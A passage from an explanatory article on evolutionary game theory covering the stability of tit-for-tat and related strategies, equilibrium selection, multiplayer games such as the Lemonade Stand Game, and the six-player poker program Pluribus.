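which means when s is above about 10 per cent. The second cooperative move is necessary for lasting cooperation. Ordinary TFT would copy the opening defection, and the two players would then take turns defecting.

Suspicious TFT survives after the defectors have gone because it earns 32 against the new strategy, which earns only 30 against itself. The population settles at about 89 per cent new strategy and 11 per cent suspicious TFT, with an average score of 29.7, compared with 10 for the defectors they replaced.

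### Two newcomers at once

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, challenged Axelrod's conclusion that reciprocity is evolutionarily stable. They allowed two different newcomers to be present at the same time. To resist them, the resident strategy must do at least as well as every neutral mutant against any third strategy that might appear.

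No strategy can stay on top under selection if the future matters enough. Suppose a stranger makes a move that the residents never make among themselves. The residents always give the same reply to it, but a neutral mutant can give the opposite reply. If the stranger then always cooperates with players who give the mutant's reply and always defects against players who give the residents' reply, the mutant outscores the residents, however rare the stranger is.

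For TFT, tit-for-two-tats can be the neutral mutant and suspicious TFT the stranger. Against suspicious TFT, TFT gets into alternating retaliation and earns 23.7, while tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the opening defection and earns 27. TFT and tit-for-two-tats both earn 30 in all their other matches, so tit-for-two-tats scores higher whenever suspicious TFT players are present.

This advantage lasts only while suspicious TFT survives, and suspicious TFT earns just 26.3 against TFT. But when suspicious TFT dies out, selection doesn't push tit-for-two-tats back to its earlier share. If mutation keeps reintroducing suspicious TFT, tit-for-two-tats keeps gaining, and once tit-for-two-tats passes about 65 per cent of the population, suspicious TFT can spread too.

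Requiring a strategy to resist three or more newcomers at once adds little to requiring it to resist two. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* proves, for games with a finite number of pure strategies, that a strategy with a single invasion barrier against all pairs of newcomers also resists any larger number m. The barrier against m newcomers is at least the original barrier divided by m.

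Axelrod and Hamilton had called TFT evolutionarily stable, so published results seemed to conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* shows that the researchers were using different conditions for stability. All the conditions require that no newcomer M score more against the residents than the residents score against each other. They differ in what they require if M ties.

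| Condition | Requirement if the newcomer ties | Does TFT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | None | Yes |
| Neutral stability | V(S, M) ≥ V(M, M) | Yes |
| ESS | V(S, M) > V(M, M) | No |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition | V(S, K) ≥ V(M, K) for every strategy K | No |

Axelrod's condition is the same as the Nash condition, and ALLD meets it as well.

### A way out of every equilibrium

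The absence of an ESS doesn't prove that every population will change, because a neutral mutant might be harmless. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved the stronger result that if the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage.

The two paths above suggest why no strategy stays on top. Players who cooperate in equilibrium rely on a threat to retaliate, and a mutant that wouldn't retaliate earns the same as they do until somebody defects. When players don't cooperate fully, a different neutral mutant can arise, one that would respond to an unexpected offer of cooperation but earns the same as they do until somebody makes the offer.

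The theorem doesn't establish how easily mutation will find such a path. *In and Out of Equilibrium* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2010), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the paths could be rare among all possible strategies, but reports that simulations find them.

*No Strategy Can Win* represents each strategy in these simulations as a machine like the two-state machine for TFT, but with no limit on the number of states. A mutation adds a state, removes one, changes the move that a state makes or redirects a transition between states. Every player starts with ALLD. In each generation, players meet in random pairs, and the program draws the next generation with probabilities proportional to payoffs. García and van Veelen used T = 4 instead of 5 and a continuation probability of 0.75, so games lasted four rounds on average. Each player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation,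 so a mutant appeared about once every 20 generations in a population of 512 and about once every 10 in a population of 1,024.

Cooperation rose and collapsed repeatedly in both populations. The researchers calculated the best reply to each common strategy and found that large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the exits from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Selection kept returning populations to strategies that no single newcomer could beat, but not to the same strategy each time.

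A short simulation can end before this happens. David Fogel's 1993 simulations of similar machines mostly ran for 200 generations, which was long enough for cooperation to appear but too short to show whether it would collapse. Kristian Lindgren's simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and produced cycles.

For games without mistakes, García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not escape the cycles, because their theory covers every deterministic rule for choosing moves from past play.

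### Stability with mistakes

Neutral mutants exist because some situations never arise among the residents. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises eventually. Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a strategy can then be an ESS, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

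Ordinary TFT doesn't qualify, because a TFT player would do better to forgive another player's mistaken defection than to retaliate. Boyd found that TFT qualifies if it is modified so that a player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without defecting in response.

ALLD qualifies too, so mistakes can make defection stable as well as cooperation. If an ALLD player cooperates by accident, suspicious TFT cooperates in reply and loses a point, which breaks its tie with ALLD. The loss is small when mistakes are rare. With a 1 per cent error rate, suspicious TFT loses about 0.1 of the 10 points it would otherwise earn in a match, and chance can easily outweigh that difference in a small population.

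Stability also depends on the order of moves. Win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable when players move at the same time, but none of the cooperative equilibria that Park and colleagues found for players who take turns is evolutionarily stable.

### How large an invasion a strategy can resist

Bendor and Swistak (1995) examined the conflicting claims about TFT in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* and looked for a weaker sense in which cooperation might be stable. Neutral stability alone doesn't favour cooperation, because neutrally stable strategies exist for every level of cooperation from none to full. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997), they concluded that part of Axelrod's account was false, but that conditionally cooperative strategies that retaliate do have one advantage.

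Under the replicator dynamics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy can withstand every invading group as large as the resident population. Strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once have an advantage because, as matches get longer, they can withstand invading groups closer to that size. Any strategy that comes close to this limit must cooperate with its own kind in all but a finite number of rounds.

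A small share of TFT players can overturn ALLD. In a population of only these two strategies, with n expected rounds, TFT players outscore ALLD players once they make up more than 1/(2n − 3) of the population. That is about 6 per cent for ten rounds and 0.5 per cent for 100. ALLD therefore becomes easier to overturn as the expected number of rounds grows, while TFT becomes harder to overturn.

This result is useful but covers only a single invasion. A series of small invasions could reduce the residents to less than half of the population, and a group they could once have resisted might then replace them. Mistakes also limit the result, because TFT players who make mistakes cannot withstand even a tiny group of TFT players who make fewer.

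How large an invasion a strategy can resist is also a poor guide to how common it will be. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with mutation and mistakes, 90 per cent of runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated 91.7 per cent of those runs. Yet defectors can overturn win-stay, lose-shift with a much smaller group than they need to overturn TFT.

### How much time each strategy gets

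A population that never settles can still spend most of its time with one strategy. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied ALLC, ALLD and TFT in finite populations with mutation. The populations cycled from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD was the only one of the three that strictly outscored any rare newcomer, but under some conditions the populations spent almost all their time with TFT.

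The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose a population of 100 players evolves by the Moran process, and matches last ten rounds on average. Mutations are so rare that each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. These are the chances that a single newcomer takes over.

| Residents | ALLC newcomer | ALLD newcomer | TFT newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | – | 41% | 1% |
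| ALLD | 0% | – | 4% |
| TFT | 1% | Practically 0% | – |

If the two absent strategies are equally likely to arise by mutation, the population consists of TFT about 80 per cent of the time, ALLD 19 per cent and ALLC less than 2 per cent. TFT lasts longest because only drift can remove it. An ALLC mutant replaces TFT with the same probability as any neutral mutant, but defectors soon replace ALLC.

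These shares depend on population size. TFT outscores ALLD only when there are at least eight TFT players in a population of 100, or 61 in a population of 1,000. The first few TFT players have to survive by luck, so in very large populations ALLD lasts much longer than TFT in this three-strategy model.

The shares also depend on which mutants appear. Suppose TFT mutants arise in ALLD populations only a tenth as often as before, while everything else stays the same, including the payoffs and each mutant's chance of taking over once it appears. The population then spends 30 per cent of its time with TFT, down from 80, and 70 per cent with ALLD, up from 19.

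Realistically, some mutations are more likely than others. In García and van Veelen's machines, changing one state's move turns TFT into ALLC or ALLD, but turning a one-state ALLD machine into TFT takes several changes. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced the usual assumption that all mutations are equally likely with other plausible patterns. Cooperation became less common in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a model where players can punish those who don't contribute to a group.

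A modeller's choice of strategies can have a similar effect, since a strategy left out of the model can never arise. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes that the available strategies should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. The usual set of ALLC, ALLD and TFT fits this proposal poorly because it includes TFT but leaves out suspicious TFT, a machine with the same number of states. Suspicious TFT is a neutral mutant in an ALLD population and can open that population to cooperation.

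The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simulations by Bruce Linster that included all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two states can play. Grim generally grew to more than half of the population, but the players in these simulations made no mistakes. Mistakes ruin cooperation between Grim players, so the result is compatible with the success of win-stay, lose-shift in Nowak and Sigmund's noisy simulations.

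In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that small, repeated invasions by several strategies at once could keep a population from settling down, with cooperation rising and falling unpredictably. But *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* reports that mutation can promote cooperation. Van Veelen and Garcia expect populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, even though no equilibrium lasts.

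*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) goes further, finding that cooperation is generally stable if mutation favours certain strategies. Each strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, and the favoured strategies have at least one probability that is exactly 0 or 1. Players who always cooperate after mutual cooperation earn the full cooperative payoff of 3 points a round once they have started cooperating, whatever their other three probabilities are. Cooperation can therefore continue even if the population drifts from one such strategy to another.

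## Which stable outcome a population reaches

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, almost any level of cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, so two populations playing the same game can settle at very different payoffs. Game theorists and biologists have proposed several methods for predicting which outcome a population will reach, and these methods sometimes give different answers.

### The folk theorem

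The general result is the folk theorem. Any pair of average payoffs that two players could produce together can arise in a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than 1 point a round, the amount a player can secure by always defecting.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a proof that needs only a threat. Both players follow a fixed pattern of moves, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on. A player who departs may gain a few points at once but loses more later. The table shows five patterns that this threat supports when the continuation probability is 0.9, with each player's expected total.

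| Pattern | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| They take turns exploiting each other, starting with A | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| A always cooperates, while B defects in every second round | 15.8 | 39.5 |
| Both always defect | 10 | 10 |

Even the lopsided fourth pattern is an equilibrium. If A refused to be exploited in round two, she would earn 10 points from then on, but by accepting it she earns 14.2.

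So the advice to play an equilibrium strategy is incomplete, because players may choose strategies from different equilibria. Suppose A follows the first pattern and B follows the fourth. Both cooperate in round one, and B defects in round two as planned. A treats this as a departure from the expected pattern and defects from round three on, and B does the same from round four. They earn 14.3 and 14.8 points, although each started with an equilibrium strategy. With three or more players, expectations can conflict in more ways.

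The threat of permanent defection is believable in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. In some other games, the threat behind an equilibrium isn't believable because carrying it out would hurt the punisher too much.

A known last round doesn't narrow the choice of outcome either, if players slightly doubt each other's rationality. Kreps and colleagues had shown that a small chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat (TFT) can sustain cooperation in a match of fixed length. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that equally small doubts involving other kinds of irrationality can sustain other outcomes, with payoffs arbitrarily close to any that the folk theorem allows.

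### How starting shares decide the outcome

If a population contains only TFT and ALLD, it has just two stable outcomes, one where everyone plays TFT and one where everyone plays ALLD. Which one it reaches depends on whether TFT starts above the threshold mentioned earlier, 1/(2n − 3) for n expected rounds. The threshold follows from the match scores. Against a TFT opponent, TFT earns 3n and ALLD earns n + 4, so TFT is ahead by 2n − 4. Against an ALLD opponent, TFT earns n − 1 and ALLD earns n, so TFT is 1 point behind. If TFT's share of the population is x, it outscores ALLD when

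(2n − 4)x > 1 − x, or x > 1/(2n − 3).

The formula applies to matches of more than two expected rounds. In shorter ones, ALLD scores higher whatever the shares are.

| Expected rounds | Share TFT must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 5.9% (1/17) |
| 50 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

The threshold falls as matches get longer because TFT still loses only 1 point to each defector, while each extra round of mutual cooperation adds to its lead.

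A small difference in the starting shares can decide the outcome. Suppose matches last ten rounds on average, and TFT starts at 5 per cent of one population and 7 per cent of another, with everyone else playing ALLD. In the first population, TFT initially scores 10.05 against ALLD's 10.20, so under the replicator dynamics it shrinks and eventually disappears. In the second, TFT initially scores 10.47 against ALLD's 10.28, and it passes half of the population after 24 generations and 99 per cent after 31. Players end up earning 10 points per match in the first population and 30 in the second, and neither result could have been predicted from the payoffs alone.

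### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) set out two standards for choosing between equilibria without knowing the history. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone. In the two-strategy game, this is always TFT, because 3n is larger than n. This standard assumes that players can settle on the outcome they all prefer, and it ignores what a player loses if the others don't.

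Risk dominance takes that loss into account. *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) explains that the risk-dominant strategy is the one a player would choose if she thought her opponent equally likely to play either. In ten-round matches against such an opponent, TFT would average (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 and ALLD (14 + 10)/2 = 12. In n-round matches, TFT is risk dominant when 4n − 1 > 2n + 4, or n > 2.5, which is also when its threshold falls below one-half.

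The two standards give different answers in a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game with the same structure. Two stag hunters get 8 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 4 if the other hunts stag and 6 if the other hunts hare. Hunting stag is payoff dominant, but hunting hare is risk dominant, because it averages 5 against an opponent equally likely to do either, while hunting stag averages 4. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if more than 60 per cent of the others do it.

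Very short prisoner's dilemma matches are like this too. With 2.4 expected rounds, two TFT players earn 7.2 each, while two ALLD players earn only 2.4 each. But TFT is the risky choice, because it scores higher than ALLD only if more than 56 per cent of opponents also play it.

### Rare changes of strategy

Another way to choose among equilibria is to ask which one would survive if players occasionally changed strategy at random. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Peyton Young in the same year showed that such changes can make a single long-run prediction possible even when a game has several equilibria. In a simple version of their models with two strategies, every player normally switches to the best response to the current population, but with a small probability she picks the other strategy. These random changes replace a player's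 whole strategy, whereas noise changes a single move within a match.

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the probability of such changes approaches zero. In a population of 100 playing ten-round matches, about 6 defectors have to switch to TFT at the same time for everyone to end up cooperating, while about 94 TFT players have to switch to ALLD for everyone to end up defecting. When changes are rare, 94 at once are far less likely than 6, so the population spends nearly all its time with TFT. With two strategies, it always takes more simultaneous switches to leave the risk-dominant one, so stochastic stability selects TFT under the same condition, n > 2.5, and selects hare in the stag hunt.

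A population can take an extremely long time to reach the equilibrium predicted for the long run. Sandholm gives an example with 200 players, each with a 10 per cent chance of changing strategy in every period. More than a third of them have to change at once before the population moves to the predicted equilibrium. The expected wait is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods, or 200 billion years if each period lasts a second.

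TFT needs fewer players to change at once in ten-round matches, but the wait for this still depends heavily on population size. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of changing in each period, a population of 200 defectors needs 12 to switch at once, which takes fewer than a million periods on average. A population of 1,000 needs 59 to switch, and the average wait is nearly 10²⁶ periods. Sandholm concludes that the equilibrium a population reaches first is the better prediction unless the population is small and not growing. He is right about populations whose members meet at random, so starting shares still decide the outcome in most of them.

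Bergin and Lipman also object that players may not experiment equally often in every situation. In their game, hunters who are all catching stags already earn the highest possible payoff and have little reason to try anything else, while those hunting hares might experiment in the hope of something better. Stag replaces hare as the long-run prediction if the chance of experimenting is ε when most players hunt hare and ε raised to a power above 1.5 when most hunt stag. Merely making one rate ten times the other doesn't change the prediction as both approach zero.

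They prove that with suitably chosen rates, any stable outcome of the process without random changes can become the long-run prediction. *Coalitional stochastic stability* calls this "a kind of folk theorem for stochastic stability", and it brings back much of the original problem. But the objection has less force for TFT in ten-round matches. The power would have to be above 16 to reverse the prediction there, so if TFT players changed strategy 10 per cent of the time, defectors would have to do so less than once in 10¹⁶ chances. The TFT population would also be more stable if players experimented less when they were doing well.

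### When a single newcomer can take over

Stochastic stability allows many players to change at the same time, but biologists often start with a single mutant. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives the conditions under which a single TFT player among defectors is more likely than that to take over.

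They used the Moran process and assumed weak selection, where payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. In a large population, TFT then has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant if its threshold is below one-third, which requires 1/(2n − 3) < 1/3, or n > 3. A single TFT player starts below the threshold and needs luck to get past it, but under weak selection its disadvantage is small, and the gains its descendants make above the threshold can outweigh it.

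TFT needs longer matches in very small populations. Nowak and colleagues calculate that n must exceed 10.5 in a population of three and 6.75 in a population of four, because helping one of so few competitors puts a player at a significant disadvantage.

Strong selection can reverse the result in large populations. In the earlier example with 100 players, where reproduction was proportional to payoff, a single TFT player had a 4 per cent chance of taking over from ALLD, four times the neutral chance. With 1,000 players, that chance falls to roughly 0.07 per cent, below the neutral 0.1 per cent, although the threshold of 1/17 is still far below one-third.

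The next table compares the criteria, using the one-third rule for large populations under weak selection. "Neither" means that a single newcomer of either type is less likely to take over than a neutral one.

| Game | Threshold for TFT or stag | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance and stochastic stability | One-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 rounds | 71% | TFT | ALLD | ALLD |
| 2.4 rounds | 56% | TFT | ALLD | Neither |
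| 2.75 rounds | 40% | TFT | TFT | Neither |
| 10 rounds | 6% | TFT | TFT | TFT |
| Stag hunt | 60% | Stag | Hare | Neither |

For TFT and ALLD, the criteria disagree only when matches last between two and three rounds on average. Their agreement on longer matches is less reassuring than it looks, because each comparison includes only these two strategies.

### How the list of strategies affects the prediction

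Adding one strategy can change the prediction. The earlier population of 100 played ALLD about 19 per cent of the time because ALLC players could drift in and let defectors invade. If ALLC were not available, the population would play TFT nearly all the time.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) examines how often modellers' choices have this kind of effect. ALLC, ALLD and TFT are three of the eight rules that specify a first move, a reply if the opponent just cooperated and a reply if the opponent just defected. In simulations with T = 4 instead of 5, populations limited to those three rules cooperated somewhat more than populations that could use all eight. Two of the three favour cooperation, so a population choosing among them at random would contain more cooperators than defectors. The full set also includes less familiar rules, such as one that cooperates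 once and then always defects, which can become about as common as ALLD.

The effect is larger in models of punishment. García and Traulsen compare three versions of a game in which members of a group can contribute to a common pool, contribute nothing, or stay out for a fixed payoff. Players can also give up some of their payoff to punish others.

- **Four strategies.** Only contributors can punish, and they can punish only those who take part without contributing. Punishing contributors become the most common type, and cooperation is high.
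- **Twenty-four strategies.** Anyone can punish anyone, including contributors and those who stay out. Cooperation collapses.
- **Nine strategies.** Contributors and non-contributors can punish each other, but those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. Cooperation recovers.

Reputation models can change in the same way. In these models, players use strangers' reputations to decide whether to help them, and a social norm determines how each act affects a player's reputation. If everyone must use one strict norm, players choose only among four rules for acting on reputations, and cooperation is common. If players can also choose among 16 norms, there are 64 combinations and cooperation collapses. Players with different norms can behave identically and earn the same, so the norms drift until they no longer protect cooperation.

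García and Traulsen's rule of including all strategies of equal complexity is a good check on models whose strategies favour the expected result, but the modeller still has choices to make. The nine-strategy and 24-strategy models differ in whether players who stay out can punish or be punished, and which assumption fits depends on the situation. For example, people who stay home from a group hunt may not know who did their share, and so may not know whom to punish.

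### Clusters of reciprocators

The calculations so far assume that players meet at random. If TFT players meet each other more often than that, they can spread from far below the threshold. Suppose they are so rare that defectors almost never meet one, but a share r of each TFT player's matches is with another TFT player. Defectors earn n, so TFT does better when

3nr + (n − 1)(1 − r) > n, or r > 1/(2n + 1).

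For ten rounds, r must exceed 1/21, so a few TFT players can start cooperation in a very large population of defectors if more than about 4.8 per cent of their matches are with each other.

Much of the difference comes from repetition. In a single round, cooperators would need to spend more than a third of their matches with each other to outscore the defectors around them. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the corresponding condition for the one-shot donation game, r > c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit. This is Hamilton's rule from the theory of kin selection, but it also applies to unrelated players if they meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

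Defectors can't use clustering to invade a TFT population. A rare defector earns 14 against a TFT player and 10 against another defector, while TFT players earn 30 against each other. Clustering lowers a defector's score because it meets other defectors more often.

Clustering also shortens the long waits in models of stochastic stability. Sandholm describes a model by Glenn Ellison in which players stand in a circle and play only with their two neighbours. In ten-round matches, a player with one TFT neighbour and one ALLD neighbour earns 39 in total by playing TFT and 24 by playing ALLD. If two neighbours in a circle of defectors switch to TFT, the players on either side of them switch next. Cooperation then spreads by two players each period, barring further random changes. With 1,000 players and a 1 per cent chance of changing strategy, two neighbours switch at the same time about once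 every ten periods. The whole circle can be cooperating about 500 periods later, compared with a wait of nearly 10²⁶ periods when players meet at random.

The same process can spread an inferior outcome. In Bergin and Lipman's stag hunt, a player with one hare-hunting neighbour and one stag-hunting neighbour earns 10 by hunting hare and 8 by hunting stag, so a small group of hare hunters can convert a whole circle of stag hunters. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that, on any network, it is stochastically stable for everyone to play the risk-dominant strategy if players choose best responses and make random changes at a uniform rate.

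Changing the available actions can reverse this. Sandholm discusses a variant of a model by Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen in which a player can give up a little of her payoff to use both strategies and match whatever each neighbour does, as a bilingual speaker can talk to people who know only one of her languages. A player between two groups then has a reason to use both strategies instead of choosing the safer one. Once both of her neighbours can coordinate on the better outcome, she no longer needs to use both. If the loss in payoff is small enough, the better outcome becomes the only stable one in the long run.

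## Games with three or more players at once

Nearly every match discussed so far has had two players. The 63 programs in Axelrod's second tournament met in pairs, as did the members of most of the simulated populations, so a player could retaliate against one opponent without affecting her matches with the others. In six-player poker or the management of a shared fishery, three or more players take part in the same game, and each one's payoff depends on what all the others do. An equilibrium strategy can then lose in a way that is impossible in some two-player games, and it is much harder to retaliate against one player without affecting the others.

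### A guarantee for two players only

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. If such a game has two players and favours neither side, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever her opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone.

At equilibrium, each player averages 0. If one player keeps to her equilibrium strategy, by definition her opponent can't do better by changing his, so he averages at most 0 whatever he plays. Since the two payoffs add up to 0, she averages at least 0. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that two players who choose their strategies from different equilibria of such a game are still in equilibrium with each other.

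The guarantee doesn't cover the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which isn't zero-sum. It also fails in zero-sum games with three players, because when one opponent changes his strategy and gains nothing, the player can still lose to the other opponent.

In a simple example, three players each pick 0 or 1. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gains 2 points and the others lose 1 each. If all three match, nobody gains or loses points.

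Suppose all three players choose between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin. Each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time and gains 2 points, loses a point half the time, and gets 0 otherwise, for an average of 0. A player who picked 0 or 1 more often would still average 0 if the other two kept tossing coins, so tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy.

Now suppose A always picks 0, B always picks 1 and C still tosses a coin.

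| C's coin | A (always 0) | B (always 1) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

This is an equilibrium too. If A switched to 1, A would match B every time and average −0.5 instead of +0.5, and B would lose just as much by switching. C can't gain by changing either, because she matches one of the others whatever she picks, and her choice only decides which of them gets the 2 points. C uses the same strategy in both equilibria, but breaks even in one and loses a point every round in the other. A and B don't need an agreement, since each is playing a best response.

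### The Lemonade Stand Game

Martin Zinkevich invented the Lemonade Stand Game to test how programs play against unfamiliar opponents. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) describes the version used in a tournament. Each day for 100 days, three players each choose one of 12 places around an island without communicating. A player's payoff is the distance to the nearest rival clockwise plus the distance to the nearest rival anticlockwise. The payoffs add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. If two players choose the same place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three choose the same place, they get 8 each.

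Two players can hold the third to a score of 6 by standing opposite each other. If the places are numbered like the hours on a clock, the pair might stand at 12 and 6. A third player at 3 is three places from each of them and scores 6, while they score 9 each. If she moves to 1, she is one place from one rival and five from the other, so she still scores 6. The pair always shares the remaining 18, though not always equally.

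As in the odd-one-out game, the same equilibrium strategy can do well or badly. If all three players choose their places at random, each averages 8, and no place is better than any other. But a player who chooses at random against a pair standing opposite each other gets only 6.

Players can form such a pair without communicating. One stays in the same place every day, and another notices and moves opposite. Munoz de Cote and his co-authors built a program called TeamUP that measures how closely each opponent stays put or follows another player, and looks for a partner. They reran the first tournament with TeamUP added, leaving out one entry that needed several weeks of computation. TeamUP came first with an average of 8.58, ahead of the original winner, EA², with 8.46. A program that chose places at random came last of the nine with 6.96. TeamUP's regular partners were EA², which the same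 researchers had designed, and RL3, from a team at Rutgers University. The three programs had no prearranged code, unlike the Southampton team's programs in the prisoner's dilemma tournament.

TeamUP's first place is weaker evidence than EA²'s original win, because TeamUP's designers already knew the tournament's results and one of its regular partners was their own earlier program. The random program's last place is more informative, since its strategy would have averaged 8 if the other players had also chosen at random.

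### When an equal share is possible

In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask when a player can be sure of at least an equal share in a symmetric game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, and they prove two negative results.

The first concerns opponents who never change their strategies but don't all use the same one. In some games, no strategy earns an equal share against them, even if the player knows exactly what they will do. One such game is the odd-one-out game with A and B, which Ge and colleagues use in their proof with payoffs half as large.

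In the second result, the opponents all use the same strategy but can change it in response to the player's. For example, in a majority vote among three players, a player who disagrees with the other two loses 1 and they gain 0.5 each. If both opponents know how often she picks each option, they can choose the one she picks less often. Whatever probabilities she uses, she then disagrees with them at least half the time and loses at least 0.5 a round on average.

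If all her opponents use the same strategy and she knows what it is, she can always get an equal share by copying it, because everyone then plays the same way and, by symmetry, averages the same payoff. If she doesn't know the strategy, she can play at random in the first round and then copy whatever one particular opponent did in the previous round. Ge and colleagues prove that with payoffs between −1 and 1, the average loss from this version of tit-for-tat over T rounds is at most (V + 1)/T, where V measures the total effect of the opponents' strategy changes on her payoffs. If V is 9 over 1,000 rounds, for example, she loses at most 0.01 a round on average. Copying fails against A and B because they use different strategies, so whichever one she copies, the other becomes the odd one out.

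Random seating in a large pool of players has almost the same effect as giving a player opponents who all use one strategy. Ge and colleagues prove that when a player meets n − 1 opponents drawn at random from a pool of N, her average payoff differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from what she would get if they all played the pool's average strategy. For six-player games and a pool of 10,000, this bound is 0.0032.

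In the odd-one-out game, suppose half of the N other players always pick 0 and half always pick 1. A player who chooses by coin toss against two of them drawn at random averages −1/(N − 1) per round. That is −1 if the pool contains only A and B, −0.11 with ten players and −0.01 with 100. In a large pool, the rounds in which her two opponents match and she is the odd one out nearly offset the rounds in which they differ.

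Ge and colleagues also tested self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. In a majority vote against opponents who picked 1 slightly more often than 0, always picking 1 was best, but self-play settled on always picking 0 in about half of the runs. They then built a 30-player game with three options, A, B and C. Option C is the worst if more than a fifth of the players choose A, and the best otherwise. The opponents chose A about 40 per cent of the time. The copies in self-play stopped choosing A and settled on C, which lost an average of 12.67 points a round against the real opponents. A program that learned from playing those opponents chose B and gained 1 point.

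The researchers designed both games to make self-play fail, so the results don't show how often it fails in ordinary games. Similarly, their negative theorems prove only that some multiplayer games have no safe strategy. In both experiments, the program that learned from its opponents would also have lost to opponents who adapted to it.

### Pluribus

Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, did well without any such guarantee. According to Brown and Sandholm, who built it, earlier programs had beaten top humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker by approximating an equilibrium. They gave up this goal for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em because nobody knows an efficient general method for computing an equilibrium in games with more than two players. Even if they could compute one, playing it might not be wise, because if each player computes an equilibrium separately, the combined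 strategies may not be an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm's example was the Lemonade Stand Game, where the players can spread out evenly around the ring in many different ways. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, says a player can lose "even when playing an exact Nash equilibrium strategy". Brown and Sandholm instead aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players.

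Pluribus started by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it compared what it had won with what its other options would have won, and later chose the better options more often. This training took eight days on one server and cost about $144. During a real game, Pluribus also searched a few moves ahead, assuming that each player might continue in any of four ways. It never adapted to particular opponents.

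Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before each hand. The standard error was 2.5, so Pluribus was probably the better player, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain.

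In a second experiment, individual professionals played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus.

| Professional | Big blinds lost per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, played after Brown and Sandholm had submitted their final paper. His loss is too small to distinguish from breaking even.

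These results don't contradict the theorems. Facebook AI notes that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate and collude. The experiments also tested Pluribus against strong players, not against a group trying to make it lose. The five copies couldn't collude against a human either, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents and has no information about who they are.

### The prisoner's dilemma in a group

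The usual prisoner's dilemma for more than two players is the public goods game. Each of n players either contributes 1 point or keeps it. An organiser multiplies the total by a number m and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who kept their point. If k players contribute, the payoffs are

mk/n − 1 for a contributor and mk/n for everyone else.

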